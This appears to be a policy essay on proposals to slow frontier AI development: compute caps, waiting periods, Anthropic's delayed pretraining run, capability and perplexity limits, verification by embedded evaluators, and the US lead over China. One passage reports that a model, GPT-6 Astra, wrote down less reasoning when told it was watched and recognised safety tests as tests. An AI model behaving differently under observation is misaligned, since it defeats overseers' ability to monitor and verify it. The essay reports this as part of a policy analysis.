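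In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) prefers to cap the compute that companies use for AI research and development. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown than the companies propose. A cap on research and development compute covers experiments and failed runs as well as the run that produces the final model, so nobody has to decide which of them count as training that model. It also applies to the whole company, like the rules Ball and Ramakrishnan propose.

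Someone would still have to separate the computing used for research from the computing used to serve customers. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time writing answers, which is also what it does for customers. The two may look alike from outside the data centre, so a company could label some of its research as service. Even a company that reported honestly could keep making progress by choosing its experiments better and finding better ways to use the models it has.

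The Institute for Progress plan would allow more research. Companies could continue all of it below the threshold and all but the riskiest part above it. Anthropic has voluntarily transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and similar work in recent months and is transferring more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). An auditor can easily count transfers, but they don't show how much the remaining researchers slowed down.

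### Limits on time

A rule can also require developers to wait. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had put off its next pretraining run for six weeks or more. The run was due to begin in November and will now begin in January at the earliest. Anthropic wants to use the time to strengthen its security and work on the new model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). The company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by then.

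Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. It may still use the model for safety and security research once it has confirmed the model is safe for internal use. Amodei wants a law that would make all frontier companies wait 60 to 90 days and let an agency extend the period.

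Lifland's group used its own forecasting model to estimate how much these delays would postpone full automation of AI research and automation of nearly all white-collar work. It estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by a median of about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would postpone the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress.

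By the same model, the six-week delay to pretraining would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly low. Amodei calls six weeks "substantial", and he may be right too, because he is comparing it with the gap between rival companies. All of Lifland's figures are highly uncertain, and those for the longer wait generously assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

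That last assumption matters because a waiting period needs a definition of "more powerful". Amodei's version applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities". Suppose a regulator defined this as a gain of five points on the Epoch index over the company's previous model. A company could then train four models in a row, each four points better than the last, and gain 16 points, more than a year of progress at the recent rate, without having to wait. The regulator could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait. The second model would then be eight points ahead and have to wait.

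The rule also has to define when training ends, which is unclear if a developer keeps training the same model with reinforcement learning. It has to separate safety research from capability research, but some work is both. For example, a better method for finding errors in a model's reasoning could make the model safer and more capable.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can check almost none of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, nobody will see pretraining begin, and the company decides what counts as safety research. Some indirect evidence for the delay comes from a 26 October filing, in which Anthropic told investors that it had postponed pretraining a new model by more than a month. A false statement there would have carried legal risk, and Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule probably changed. Rivals would need stronger evidence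 before delaying their own training by weeks.

Meanwhile, Anthropic can keep improving its models. It can run smaller experiments before January, post-train the base models it already has, and use its previous best model for capability research during the 14 days. It can also keep selling new products. Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, after the company had decided on the delay.

### What Amodei and Altman leave open

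In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the first of his two essays on slowing down, Amodei proposed that companies take enough time to make their models safe, without halting training, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. He also called for "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" among companies in democratic countries. Limiting a rate requires a unit of progress, such as index points gained or loss reduced per year, but the outline of his plan does not name one.

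To make checking possible, he proposed embedding evaluators in each company with access like an employee's, as some bank supervisors have. These evaluators could verify a start date or a 14-day wait by reading training logs and seeing which model the researchers were using. They could also check loss and compute without publishing a company's secrets. Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

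In the second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues for slowing down. Alongside the waiting period, he proposes risk assessments, mandatory tests, embedded evaluators and a rule blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this rule to caps on compute. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he would leave the thresholds to a qualified agency and gives no values for them.

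This continues a shift Anthropic had already planned. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the company's earlier proposal to regulate developers that trained models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and met a revenue or spending test. Anthropic expected the compute needed for a dangerous model to fall, so it wanted to move to capability thresholds later. But "matching" improvements in safety are at least as hard to measure as capability. A developer could keep improving capabilities the tests don't cover, and could improve any capability as long as its safeguards passed.

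Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published the statement *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's second essay. It proposes limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and these limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. It says that perplexity, used with other evaluations, is the most promising basis for setting the limits. It also says that the conditions for passing the first limit should concern monitorability, which is how well people can observe what a model is doing and why.

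The statement does not specify values for the limits or who would verify or enforce them. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman himself called them "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. A limit relative to people also needs a human reference point, but people don't assign a probability to every token they read, so a loss of 0.70 doesn't by itself show how far a model exceeds human intelligence.

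Monitorability needs a measure too. Rodriguez says that GPT-6 Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading, and that it recognised about half of its safety tests as tests. A model could therefore pass a monitorability test and behave differently in ordinary use, so the condition for lifting a limit may be harder to verify than the limit itself.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a ban instead. Their bill would outlaw AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). To enforce the ban, officials would have to recognise such a system before anyone finished building it, so they would need to cap some input or test earlier versions.

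### Does a pause need a definition of "more powerful"?

The Future of Life Institute faced this objection in 2023, but the events of 2026 show it is too strong. A company that wants to stop can name the models or the training run it is stopping. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September without any agreed way to rank models, and Anthropic postponed a training run by choosing a later date.

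The objection is much stronger against an agreement between companies. OpenAI complains in its statement that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Companies that make an agreement need a shared test of compliance, but it doesn't have to measure power. They could agree to start no pretraining before a certain date, or to give up certain chips. They would then need to define "pretraining run" or "training chip". The boundaries of these terms are disputed (a developer could continue pretraining an old model and call it an update), but defining them doesn't require anyone to weigh mathematics against coding.

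Broad prohibitions generally need less measurement. Regulators enforcing a pause on all large training runs only have to identify those runs. If a rule lets most development continue and stops only the dangerous part, they have to determine which development is dangerous, so moderate proposals often depend most on a good measure.

The opposite argument is that a rough proxy will do if the limit includes a safety margin. If 10²⁶ FLOP seems dangerous, a government could set the cap at 10²⁵ and not worry about small errors. How long the margin lasts depends on how fast efficiency improves:

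years until the margin is gone = ln(margin) / ln(yearly gain)

| Margin | Gain of 3 times a year | 6 times a year | 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 7 months |
| 100 times | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 13 months |

A tenfold margin is therefore enough for a six-month pause, even at the fastest rate in the table, and probably enough for a year. It is not enough for an indefinite slowdown unless the cap keeps being lowered. Efficiency also doesn't always improve steadily. The roughly tenfold saving in pretraining compute that Epoch AI attributes to reinforcement learning would have used up the whole margin by itself.

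The margin also makes the limit affect more models. Under Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2026, lowering a limit from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP would roughly triple the number. A reporting duty would then create more paperwork, but under a pause developers would have to give up many more projects, most of them probably harmless.

I think a rough proxy is good enough for a short pause with a fixed end date, especially if the limit counts post-training. The case for a better measure is strong when governments or companies want to control the pace for years, or to let development continue up to a set threshold.

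### Rivals abroad

A common objection to any slowdown is that Chinese companies would carry on and take the lead. A government considering a slowdown therefore has to know how far ahead its own companies are. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at 6 to 7 months, and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 if Chinese companies could not follow closely behind American ones. Following closely helps them because they can, for instance, distill American models and adopt methods that others have already shown to work.

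On those estimates, China gains about seven months by following American companies. ChinaTalk argues that if those companies held back each new model for an extra six months, their Chinese rivals would have about six months' less progress to learn from, and the real gap might hardly change. Limits on compute or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

Part of the reason is that each further step in ability takes several times as much compute. If effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year, a company that loses half of its compute falls behind by

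ln 2 / ln 15 = 0.26 years,

or about three months. This counts the loss only once. If the smaller budget also slowed research into better methods, the company would continue to fall further behind.

Public scores measure a six-month lead badly. Such a lead is about seven points on the Epoch index. If each model's score is uncertain by three points in either direction and the errors are independent, the difference between two scores is uncertain by about 4.2 points, so a measured lead of six months could be anything from about two months to nearly ten. If no deal with China is possible, Lifland's fallback is for America to develop AI as slowly as it can without losing to China. A government could hardly set that pace precisely when its estimate of the lead is so uncertain. It would also see only the models that Chinese companies had released.

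An agreement with China would make the size of the lead less important and verification more important. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty allows countries to check on each other using methods including satellites, thermal imaging and intercepted signals. Countries can use these to find a large data centre and roughly estimate its power use. The same methods are much less likely to show whether its chips are training a model or serving customers, and they would not reveal a model's loss or a 14-day wait. Governments that distrust each other can therefore verify limits on chips and very large data centres more easily than limits on methods, loss or time. Fist and colleagues recommend developing better verification technology now, before it is needed for an agreement.
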